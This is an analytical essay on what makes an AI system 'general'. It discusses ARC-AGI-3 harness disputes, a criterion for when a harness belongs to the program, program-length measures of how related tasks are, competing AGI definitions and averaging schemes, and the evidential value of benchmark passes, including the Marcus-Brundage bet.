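ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, with the adapter and its highest reasoning effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even in games they solved. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person or better.

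### Is memory a form of help?

The argument over these harnesses began in July, when OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on puzzle games. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The harness kept a record of Sol's past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also started to drop the oldest part.

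OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning, and it had the model's history summarized, instead of cutting off the beginning, when the history grew too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. Both settings are standard in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI did not invent them for the games.

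OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, and it tested only its own model, on games that anyone can study. ARC Prize's tests of Astra are stronger evidence because they used unpublished games, and the difference was even larger. Oddly, with the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", but only 17.5% when the effort was "low". This may be because a model with no private reasoning has to write its reasoning in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

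With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". At that setting there should be little or no private reasoning to preserve, so most of the improvement probably came from how the adapter keeps and condenses the conversation. The run with the adapter cost about $23,000, compared with $50,000 for the run with the Standard harness.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI in July that a standardized setup without any provider's special settings keeps comparisons fair. Its more basic argument is that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, because the harness provides all the information a player needs and the model can write itself notes. People solved the games on first contact, without briefing or external tools.

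But the people who took the test kept their memories throughout. A harness that discards a model's reasoning after each move, leaving it only a few notes, therefore puts the model at a disadvantage to the people it is compared with, and OpenAI is right that the resulting score partly measures the loss of memory. ARC Prize could answer that memory is part of a person, while a model that needs outside software to remember things is incomplete without it. That is a fair criticism of the model, but a much weaker criticism of the program, which always includes some software besides the model's weights.

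Both organizations accept that a harness full of advice about the games would be worthless as evidence of generality, so their disagreement is narrower than it first appears. According to the technology blog Noqta, Chollet would prohibit harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allow general-purpose settings that any customer can use. ARC Prize now reports and labels both scores. The Standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions. That doesn't mean the adapter score belongs to something other than the AI, as The Next Web's headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* implies, because the Standard score also came from a harness, and Astra would have scored nothing without one.

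### A criterion for the boundary

ARC Prize originally set the boundary of the system at the API, the interface through which customers send requests to a model. ARC Prize supplied no tools, but a developer could run tools behind the API without ARC Prize seeing them. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will end up behind the API. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step. Outside researchers first applied this technique to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model.

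The technique gave the same kind of help before and after the move. A line at the API is practical for a leaderboard, but whose server a piece of software runs on has no bearing on whether people have done part of the solving. The definition of a working general AI depends on exactly that, because it leaves no problem-specific work to people. It suggests this criterion:

*A harness belongs to the program if it stays fixed across unrelated problems and its makers built it without knowledge of those problems.*

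The harness has to stay the same for every problem, and its makers have to know nothing about the problems. ARC Prize's replay harness meets the first condition, since it is the same software for all 25 public games, but fails the second because its makers put the solutions into it. A company could meet the second condition and fail the first. Suppose it has ten harnesses, all finished before anyone had seen a particular game, and an engineer studies the game and picks the most suitable one. The engineer's choice could be a large part of the solution. If software made the choice in the same way for every problem, the ten harnesses and the selector would together count as one fixed harness.

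"Without knowledge" should mean without the kind of knowledge that would be useless for an unrelated problem. Anyone who adds a memory to a harness knows that some tasks are long, but that is acceptable because it applies to a clinic's timetable as much as to a maze. How strictly to apply this test depends on what someone is claiming. A harness with good general advice on grid puzzles could be part of a program that is general across grid puzzles, but its results would be poor evidence for a program that is also supposed to diagnose amplifiers.

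Every new problem also needs a connection to the program. Someone has to turn the colored grid into text and pass the model's moves back to the game. This is part of stating the problem, as long as the connection doesn't help solve it. A connection that also picked out the important objects or hid the useless buttons would include advice on how to solve the problem.

### Memory, code, prompts and people

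By this criterion, memory belongs to the program if it starts empty or contains only material useful for all kinds of work. A model that keeps its reasoning while playing tu93 can do the same while scheduling sixty appointments. What the model writes into its memory counts as its own work, even when the notes are about a single game. But if a developer fills the memory beforehand with notes on how ARC-AGI-3 games usually end, those notes are human help, even if the model uses them well.

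A code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes, passes for the same reason. It contains no information about any game, and programmers use interpreters for nearly everything. ARC Prize still has good reason to report results with an interpreter separately, because its human testers didn't even have a scratch pad. The system and the people should work under similar conditions if the claim is that the system matched them, but this isn't necessary if the claim is only that one program solved the problem by itself.

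A prompt written for a particular game is not acceptable. Telling the model that "the moving shapes are guards, so wait until they turn away" might save it fifty actions, but wouldn't help it with a different kind of task, such as dealing with a landlord's letter. ARC Prize's prompt is acceptable because it only states the task. A prompt that tells the model to try each key once before making a plan is harder to judge. It doesn't contain the solution to any game, but whoever wrote it evidently had games in mind, so it should count as preparation if the claim covers more than games.

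A human operator is never part of the program, but not every human action invalidates a result. Restarting a crashed computer or copying the program's moves onto a real board does not help solve the problem. An operator who tells the program that a blue door is worth another look has helped it, even if the program would have tried the door eventually.

### Harnesses built for the benchmark

Harnesses in use are often mixtures. The chipmaker NVIDIA reported a score of 100% on the 25 public games with Claude Opus 5 and an agent system called AVO. NVIDIA had first used AVO to speed up small programs for its graphics chips. In one seven-day run, the agent explored more than 500 ideas and kept 40 versions of the code. AVO has a lasting memory and a supervisor program that redirects the main agent when it keeps repeating itself. Both would be useful for many kinds of work, and the same agent worked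 on both chip software and puzzle games.

The connection to the games is more doubtful. NVIDIA built a new interface for ARC-AGI-3 and took several of its elements from VISTA, a harness that had already completed all 183 levels of the public games, so its engineers had a good idea of what worked on these games. Opus 5's 30% score is also for the harder semi-private games and a different level of reasoning effort, so it would be wrong to credit AVO with raising that score to 100%. NVIDIA itself warns against this comparison. A run on the private games could separate what AVO contributes from what its builders knew about the public games.

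*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened, and plan with it. With two Claude models, Schema scored about 99% on the public games. But the team reran every game that scored below 80 with a stronger model and kept the higher score. This selection was automatic and used the same rule for every game, but it depended on a score that players never see. A clinic that needs a timetable has no such score, so this procedure would not work there unless someone first graded the attempt.

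The system in *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) comes closer to meeting the criterion. It had earlier played Pokémon games, and it starts with no memory, hand-made tools or advice about the game. While it plays, the model writes facts into a memory, saves useful code as skills, and revises its own instructions. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system scored 20.5% on the public games, and 62% of its actions came from skills it had saved. The same model had scored 0.4% on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's minimal harness, though the public games are easier.

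Karten's team made three changes for ARC-AGI-3. They preserved the model's train of thought while it edited its notes, added a confidence rating to each memory, and had the system review its notes whenever it finished a level or lost. A confidence rating would be just as useful for diagnosing an amplifier. The reviews suit games in particular, but they contain no hints about how to win one. These are small departures from the criterion, so it seems reasonable to credit most of the 20.5% to the program. The score is also much less impressive than 100%, which shows why a public score means little without knowing how people prepared the system.

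ARC Prize's contest openly allows preparation. Entrants run their systems on limited hardware without internet access, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the contest systems as purpose-built. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.6%, having also won an early round with its agent The Duck. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.6% on the contest's public leaderboard. The entry used an open model, and each of its agents tested guesses about a game's rules and recorded the confirmed ones in files.

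Frieder's agents did not train on the test games, and keeping notes in files is a general technique. But the team had to compress the model, adapt the software that runs it, and tune the system for this one contest. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than to any one component. The compression and much of the other engineering could be reused for other work. To the extent that people made the remaining choices with these games in mind, the score partly measures their skill. The score is still good evidence that a system small enough for one graphics card can learn unfamiliar games, which is a narrower claim than that the system is a general AI.

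### What Metaculus means by "unified"

The forecasting website Metaculus sets a related condition in a question about when someone will first build, test and publicly announce a general AI. To qualify, a system must assemble a complicated model car from instructions, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems, and pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a person. The system must also be "unified", which means it should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while assembling the car.

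Metaculus sets this condition because developers could otherwise pass by building a separate subsystem for each test and packaging them as one product. Such a package would be like the menu that offers Deep Blue and Watson, but with four programs instead of two. The harness criterion also excludes it, but for a different reason: its makers would have designed each part knowing which test it had to pass. Both conditions allow specialized modules, as long as the system uses the same ones for cars, exams and conversation.

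The ability to explain is only an indirect sign of unity. A language model placed in front of four separate subsystems might give a fluent account of why the car needed its rear axle next, even though another subsystem had made the decision and the model was guessing at the reason. A system could also solve every problem by itself and be bad at explaining how. But outsiders can try this test on a finished system without help from the company that made it. Finding out what the makers of a harness knew when they built it usually requires their records, or new problems they could not have seen.

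## How broad a range, and what makes two problems unrelated

The breadth of a program's range depends on how different its problems are, which is harder to measure than their number. Metaculus requires only four kinds of task, but they have so little in common that a program that passed all four would have a better claim to be general than one that solved a thousand chess positions.

### Counting tasks

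Chollet distinguishes a task from a situation. Chess is one task, and each position on the board is a situation within it. A program can practise on a huge number of situations and still practise only one task. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game *Dota 2*, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it within days.

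Counting tasks is better than counting situations, but a long list of tasks can still exaggerate a program's range. Suppose a program passes a hundred multiple-choice exams, in subjects from accountancy to zoology. Each exam requires it to recall something from a textbook and pick one of four answers. A program with that one skill and a large library could pass all hundred and still be unable to make the clinic's timetable. Chollet similarly objects that benchmarks combining many tasks still test particular skills, and not the ability to handle something new, as long as developers can prepare for each task.

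### Comparing programs by length

Two problems are unrelated if work done for one is of no use for the other. Program length offers a way to put a number on this. Let L(A) be the length of the shortest program that solves every case of problem A, L(B) the same for problem B, and L(A, B) the length of the shortest program that solves both. Then

*saving = L(A) + L(B) − L(A, B).*

If two problems have nothing in common, the joint program is the two separate programs put together, and combining them saves almost no code. The clinic's scheduler and a German translator, for example, would share almost nothing. Chess and checkers both need a board, a list of legal moves and a procedure for looking ahead. A joint program needs the look-ahead procedure only once, so it is noticeably shorter than the two separate programs combined.

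The saving depends on the best possible programs, not on how the program under test works. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion to a 2025 book on the dangers of advanced AI, describes two people who move to a new town. Alice memorizes the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. For each new destination, Alice has to memorize another route, but Beth needs only a little planning. Even if Alice learned to drive to five hundred addresses, one map and one method of reading it would cover them all, so measured by program length they are a single problem.

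With only three destinations, however, Alice's list is shorter than the map. Similarly, the shortest program for a single chess position prints the best move, and a thousand such programs would have nothing in common. The comparison is informative only for problems with so many possible cases that a list of answers would be longer than a method for finding them.

Anyone who compares problems in this way also has to specify what the program can look up. Without books, a program that takes a law exam would consist mostly of facts about law, and one that takes a chemistry exam would consist mostly of facts about chemistry. Combining them would save only one copy of the short part that reads questions and picks answers, so the two exams would look almost unrelated. If the programs can consult textbooks, the facts become part of the input, and the two programs are nearly identical.

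The same applies to language. The clinic's timetable, the landlord's letter and the faulty amplifier seem to share almost nothing except a little backtracking. But if all three requests arrive in ordinary English, each program also needs a part that understands English. That may be its longest part, and a joint program needs it only once. Hardly any two problems that people bring to a language model are therefore completely unrelated, so it is more realistic to ask for problems whose programs share little beyond the ability to understand the request.

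### How alike two games can be in ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize used a version of this comparison when it designed its puzzle games. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two independent solvers put together. If it could, they considered the games probably too similar. Suppose that each of two games has a solver of 500 lines, so that the two together have 1,000:

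| Length of the joint solver | Lines saved | Saving as a share of 1,000 | Too similar by this rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 lines | 100 | 10% | No |
| 700 lines | 300 | 30% | No |
| 500 lines | 500 | 50% | Yes |

In the middle row, the two games share 300 of the 500 lines that each needs, but both still pass the rule.

The rule is weak because a joint solver can hardly ever be short enough to trigger it. A program that solves both games also solves the first game by itself, so it can't be shorter than the shortest solver for that game. It can't be shorter than the shortest solver for the second game either. Therefore

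*L(A, B) ≥ the larger of L(A) and L(B) ≥ half of L(A) + L(B).*

The largest possible saving is 50%, and it requires the two shortest solvers to be equal in length and the joint solver to be no longer than either. If one game needs 700 lines and another needs 300, and the smaller game is part of the larger one, the joint solver has 700 lines. That is a saving of 30%, which the rule allows.

In practice the saving can be a little larger, since nobody can be sure of having found the shortest solver. If both 500-line programs contain wasted code, a more careful programmer might write a joint solver of 450 lines. But the rule will mostly catch near-duplicates. Dividing the saving by the length of the shorter solver would be stricter. The three pairs in the table would then score 20%, 60% and 100%, and the game inside a game would also score 100%.

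Besides using this rule, ARC Prize's designers reviewed each other's ideas before building anything, tried to avoid resemblances to existing video games, and gave each game several mechanics. They also limited the games to ideas that people have without schooling, such as objects, symmetry, gravity, and things that act with a purpose. This keeps stored facts from mattering much, but it also gives all the games something in common. A perfect score on 55 of them is therefore good evidence of generality across unfamiliar grid games, but much weaker evidence about letters and amplifiers.

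### Definitions that set a range and a level

Most definitions of AGI specify a range of tasks and a standard of performance, but not a way to measure how far apart two problems are. The ranges and standards differ enough that the same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another.

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks. The contribution of each task to a system's intelligence is roughly

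*value of the task × average of [skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)].*

He measures most of these quantities by program length. Priors are the share of the shortest solution that the system already contains when it starts. Experience is the relevant, new information it receives during practice, also as a share of the solution. Generalization difficulty is the share that neither the starting system nor the simplest program that did well in practice can supply. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task that is equally difficult for both, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs 0.3 of experience and the second needs 0.7. The score divides by priors plus experience, which is 0.4 for the first system and 0.8 for the second, so the first scores twice as high on this task.

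The formula is meant to stop developers from getting a high score through built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. By this formula, a system that already contains the solution to every task has zero intelligence, however useful it is, because it has nothing left to generalize. Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. ARC-AGI-3 instead counts a player's actions, and defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

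Chollet treats generality as a matter of degree. At the lower end, a system handles new cases of a known task, such as recognizing cats in new photographs. A more flexible system can handle a whole area of activity, including situations its makers didn't foresee. His examples are a car that can drive itself anywhere and a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. At the upper end, a system can take on entirely new tasks across the range of human experience. His definition depends on a range of tasks that people have chosen, unlike the Legg-Hutter measure, which covers every environment a computer could simulate.

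Google DeepMind's 2023 framework, "Levels of AGI", separates breadth from skill more clearly than most definitions. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes its definition of generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains the separate scale for performance. A "Competent" general system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a "Virtuoso Narrow AI". The leading systems of about 2024 are "Emerging AGI", the lowest general level.

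This is close to the distinction between being general and being general at a human level. The framework defines generality as a range but sorts systems into just two columns, narrow and general. Its general column requires a "wide range" of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, which is hardly more precise than the phrase in the EU's AI Act. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between the two, for varied and complex tasks across several domains. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that it is also unclear how to convert human percentiles into levels, and that there is no agreed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks.

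Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, give a much more definite range. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of human test results. Each of ten areas is worth 10 points:

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
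|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their totals don't show how current systems would score. The zeros for memory storage also depend on what counts as part of the system. With a harness that saves notes and retrieves them weeks later, the same model could score some of those points.

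Matching a well-educated adult also isn't quite the same as scoring 100%. A deaf adult would lose all 10 points for auditory processing and another 2 for the auditory part of working memory, leaving at most 88%, but nobody would conclude that deaf people lack general intelligence. The list is therefore more useful for describing strengths and weaknesses than for setting a pass mark. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to "Levels of AGI" with its own list of mental abilities, argues that existing benchmarks still don't cover the full range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

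OpenAI's 2018 charter sets the range by economic value, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This standard demands great skill but leaves largely open how the systems achieve it. Read literally, the plural "systems" would allow a separate program for each occupation, each built by its own team of engineers. Together these programs would transform the economy, but each would be specialized, as Deep Blue and Watson were.

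| Definition | A system it would admit | A definition that would exclude the same system |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet's, as ARC Prize applies it | A program that learns any new skill as quickly as a person does, but has only just started and knows almost nothing | Hendrycks and colleagues': it would score nothing for general knowledge |
| "Levels of AGI", at its lowest general level | A leading chatbot of about 2024 | Hendrycks and colleagues': GPT-4 scored 27% |
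| Hendrycks and colleagues' | A program that equals a well-educated adult in all ten areas but has no professional training | OpenAI's: it could not outperform trained people at most paid work |
| OpenAI's | A program that does most paid work better than people but cannot hear | Hendrycks and colleagues': it would score at most 88% |

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the third disagreement and describe their subject as human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI. None of the four systems is absurd, though people have built only the chatbot.

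### What an average hides

A single total can conceal large gaps in a program's range. Hendrycks and colleagues add up ten equally weighted areas, which is the same as taking their average, so excellent mathematics can make up for having no memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a general system should be adequate everywhere, and that strength in one area should not fully compensate for failure in another. He replaces the ordinary average of n scores with a power mean:

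*M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p).*

The number p controls how much the formula lets high scores compensate for low ones. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary, or arithmetic, mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

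Take a program that scores 90 on three kinds of task and 1 on the fourth:

- arithmetic mean: (90 + 90 + 90 + 1) / 4 = 67.75;
- geometric mean: (90 × 90 × 90 × 1)^(1/4) = 729,000^(1/4) ≈ 29.2;
- harmonic mean: 4 / (1/90 + 1/90 + 1/90 + 1/1) ≈ 3.9.

A second program that scores 68, 68, 68 and 67 also has an arithmetic mean of 67.75, and its other two means are almost equal to that. From the arithmetic mean alone, we couldn't tell which program fails at a quarter of its tasks.

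Fourati applied the formula to GPT-5's scores and got an arithmetic mean of 58%, a point higher than the total above, and a geometric mean of 16%. He also averaged M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gave 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. GPT-5 improved a good deal on GPT-4 by any of these measures, but its abilities are much less balanced than the figure of 58% suggests.

The exact figures are less reliable than the general point. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its true geometric mean is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing a zero with a millionth of full marks. The reason for choosing a millionth is not obvious, and the choice matters: a thousandth would give a geometric mean of about 31%, and a billionth about 8%. Fourati finds it encouraging that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2 (10% and 18% for two versions of the model), but a match between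 a few numbers is weak support for a formula that depends so much on how it treats zeros.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) avoids averaging. It groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use, takes a system's worst result in each family, and requires a minimum in every family for the system to reach a given level. A high minimum would exclude most people, since few of us are good at everything, but the minimum can be modest when the claim is about breadth. With a pass mark of 50, the second program in the example is broader because it passes all four kinds of task. The first passes only three, though it is better at those.

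### One factor behind many scores

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in another sense, which concerns how test scores vary together. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single factor, g, lies behind all the scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looks for a similar factor in language models by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

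His data cover 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the scores are missing. For the main analysis he uses 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks: exam questions in many subjects, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming exercises and graduate-level science. He then calculates the weighted sum of the five scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This first factor accounts for 90% of the variation. In tests of people, it usually accounts for between 40% and 60%.

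Part of the 90% arises because newer models are better at nearly everything, so a mixture of old and new models will show strong correlations whatever the models are like inside. When Krakauer removes the steady improvement over time, the figure drops to 77%. He also compares models released close together. The first factor accounts for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those from April to September 2024. He attributes this fall to specialization, as companies stopped following the same approach of larger models and more data. Each group contains only seven models. A further fall to 64%, on four benchmarks, is based on just four models, and Krakauer treats it as only suggestive.

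Krakauer also argues that the common factor conceals trade-offs. When he removes it, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks become negative, which he takes to mean that a gain in one ability brings a loss in another. But the method would produce mostly negative correlations anyway. The common factor is nearly an equal average of the five scores, so after he subtracts it, each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero, and if some are positive, others must be negative. With five benchmarks, the average correlation between remainders must be close to −0.25, and his is −0.24. The negative correlations are therefore not good evidence of a trade-off, though his grouping of competition mathematics with graduate science, and of school arithmetic with programming, may still be informative.

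Even a perfect common factor would not show that any one model is general, because correlations describe differences between models, while generality concerns what a single model can do. Suppose three models score 30%, 60% and 90% on an exam, and 1%, 2% and 3% on making timetables. The scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the variation, but the best model still fails at nearly every timetable. Conversely, if every model in a group scored about 95% on every test, with small random differences, there would be no common factor, although each model would be very broad.

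A common factor doesn't even require a common ability. Imagine three companies that each sell a chess program, a translation program and a scheduling program, all written separately. Richer companies hire better engineers for all three. Scores on the three tasks would correlate strongly because of the companies' budgets, even though none of the programs is general. Krakauer recognizes that shared training text and competition between companies over the same benchmarks could have a similar effect in his data.

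Chollet makes the comparison with physical fitness. If we tested people on sprinting, marathons, swimming and basketball throws, their results would correlate, and we could reasonably speak of a general factor of fitness. But that factor would cover only the range of things we chose to test, so it wouldn't show that a fit person can handle any physical environment, such as the bottom of the ocean or the surface of Venus.

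For the same reason, the fall from 92% to 77% does not mean that models became less general. Their average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% over the same period. They improved at all five kinds of task while differing more in what they were best at. Krakauer writes that a claim to be approaching AGI should be a claim about how these correlations change over time. That would be reasonable if AGI were a property of a population of models, but people who make the claim usually mean a single program.

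### Whether generality can have a definition

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that generality is a meaningful concept despite these difficulties, because humans are plainly more general than fruit flies, and a person learns more varied things than a mouse does. It concedes that there is no mature formal theory of generality, and that nobody has a satisfactory way to quantify the challenges and environments a general mind should cope with. But people used "hot" and "cold" successfully long before anyone had a theory of temperature, and the lack of a theory mainly made close cases hard to judge.

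The website's advice is to ask how much a system learns, not how much it knows. That would avoid giving credit for stored answers, but, as with the seed program, an ability to learn is hard to confirm without a record of unrelated things the system has learned.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes a stronger objection, that "this program is an AGI" is undefined until we specify a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score the results, and how much time, memory and computing power the program may use. Its first theorem is that the same program can qualify under one mix of tasks and fail under another. The proof takes one task that the program does well and one that it does badly, and sets the pass mark between the two scores. The program then qualifies or fails depending on which task makes up the whole mix.

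For example, suppose a program succeeds with 90% of timetables, 80% of letters and 20% of amplifiers. A clinic that needs timetables and letters would find it reliable, but a shop that repairs amplifiers would find it useless. Majumdar also proves that the highest average score we can guarantee for every possible mix of tasks is the score on the worst task, here 20%. An average can't be lower than its lowest score, and it equals that score when every customer brings an amplifier.

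These results are correct, but they apply to many useful words besides "general". We call a car reliable even though it would be useless in a swamp, because we assume a normal range of roads, and we specify the range when the difference matters. We don't need to choose a range if one program does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, because its average will be at least as high under every mix of tasks. Most real comparisons are less clear. For example, GPT-3 had a far wider range than Deep Blue but was much worse at chess. In such cases we have to choose a range, and we should say which one we chose.

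Majumdar's conclusion that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can destroy a program's generality is too strong, because his proof needs a change larger than the failure rate that the standard allows. If the standard is success on at least 95% of tasks, a program will no longer qualify after we replace 6% of the mix with a task it always fails. But a program that currently fails only 1% of the time would still qualify if we replaced 3%, because its failure rate would rise to about 4%. The theorem is a reason to test a program on a somewhat different mix from the one its developers expected, and to report how far its score falls.

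He also proves that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it is an AGI. This follows from a general result about computation that applies to nearly every interesting question about what programs do. No procedure can decide for every program whether it prints a correct FizzBuzz either, but anyone can run a particular program and check the hundred lines it prints. A test of generality can only sample a program's behavior, so its result is evidence rather than proof, like the result of a job interview.

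The most useful part of Majumdar's argument is his list of what a claim must specify. For example, a company might claim that its program, in a fixed harness, handles at least seven in ten of the scheduling problems, letters and electronic faults that ordinary customers bring, within an hour and for less than ten dollars each. People could still dispute whether three such areas are enough to call the program "general", but a sceptic could test the claim on new customers.

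## What a published demonstration must rule out

Suppose a sceptic tests the company's claim, and the program solves seven in ten of the new customers' timetable, letter and amplifier problems. A general AI could do that, but so could a program that the company's engineers had prepared for only those three kinds of problem. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that nobody can tell from the score which of the two it was.

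Roitblat objects that although a general AI would pass the test, the fact that this program passed doesn't prove it is a general AI. Logicians call this mistaken inference affirming the consequent. In his examples, you can't tell from missing cookies who took them, and a student who passes an exam may have known the subject or only the answer key.

Roitblat imagines how a company could do this with ARC's grid puzzles. It would generate every grid pattern that fits the puzzles' constraints, then pay people to pick out the sensible ones and label the transformation that each could illustrate. The model would only have to report the labels, so people would have done all the abstraction and reasoning. A company couldn't carry out this plan in full, because even a three-by-three grid in ten colors has a billion possible patterns, but a few million well-chosen puzzles might come close enough to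 the hidden ones.

### How much a pass is worth

Roitblat is right that a pass isn't proof, but the same is true of almost all evidence. A doctor can't deduce measles from a rash, because many other things cause rashes. She can still ask how often measles produces a rash like this one, and how often the alternatives do. We can make the same comparison for a test of generality:

*likelihood ratio = probability of the result if the program is general / probability of the result if it is only prepared.*

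Imagine ten hidden tasks that have nothing to do with one another. A general program solves each with probability 0.8. A program that its developers prepared for other work solves each with probability 0.2, because a little of the preparation happens to carry over. If p is the probability of success on one task, the probability of at least eight successes is

*45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰.*

The three terms cover eight, nine and ten successes, and 45 and 10 are the numbers of ways to choose which tasks fail. The result is 0.678 for the general program and 0.000078 for the prepared one, so eight successes favor generality by about 8,700 to 1. The ratio depends heavily on the choice of tasks:

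| The ten tasks | General program passes at least eight | Prepared program passes at least eight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden and unrelated | 0.678 | 0.000078 | About 8,700 |
| Hidden, in five pairs that succeed or fail together | 0.737 | 0.0067 | About 110 |
| One hidden task in ten versions | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Known beforehand, so that both programs score alike | 0.678 | 0.678 | 1 |

The odds that the program is general depend on both these ratios and what we believed before the test. Someone who had put the odds at 1,000 to 1 against would move to nearly 9 to 1 in favor after the first result, but only to 250 to 1 against after the third, and the last result should not change anyone's estimate.

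The figures of 0.8 and 0.2 are invented, and nobody knows exactly how a prepared program would have done. A small doubt about secrecy can also matter more than the number of tasks. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the developers saw the ten unrelated tasks, in which case a prepared program would do as well as a general one. Its probability of passing then rises to about 0.0069, and the ratio falls from 8,700 to 99. Adding more tasks could never raise the ratio above 100. A convincing demonstration therefore needs good reasons to think that a prepared program would have failed.

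### Ten tasks and a bet

In December 2024 the scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, chose ten tasks:

1. watch a new film, follow its plot, know when to laugh, and answer questions about the characters;
2. read new novels and answer similar questions;
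3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts;
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by talking to a non-expert;
7. write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, both fiction and non-fiction;
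8. write screenplays good enough for an Oscar;
9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize;
10. turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. They agree that eight successes would be "strong evidence for the G" in AGI. A panel of judges will decide the outcome.

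Testing a program on ten different tasks is sensible, because a program prepared for legal briefs would probably be bad at video games. The developers know the tasks in advance, but the films, novels and games can be new. Some of the tasks are closely related, though. A program that understands films will probably understand novels, and books and screenplays have a lot in common. Eight successes would therefore be weaker evidence than eight out of ten on unrelated tasks, but much stronger than success on ten versions of one task.

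The bet also allows preparation. Marcus and Brundage suggest a limit of about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort for each task, and rule out using ten completely separate systems. They reason that people don't write great screenplays without having seen a film. The comparison is fair if the program does the studying. But if engineers spend the ten weeks building a screenplay module, they are doing problem-specific work, and a pass would be weaker evidence that the program is general.

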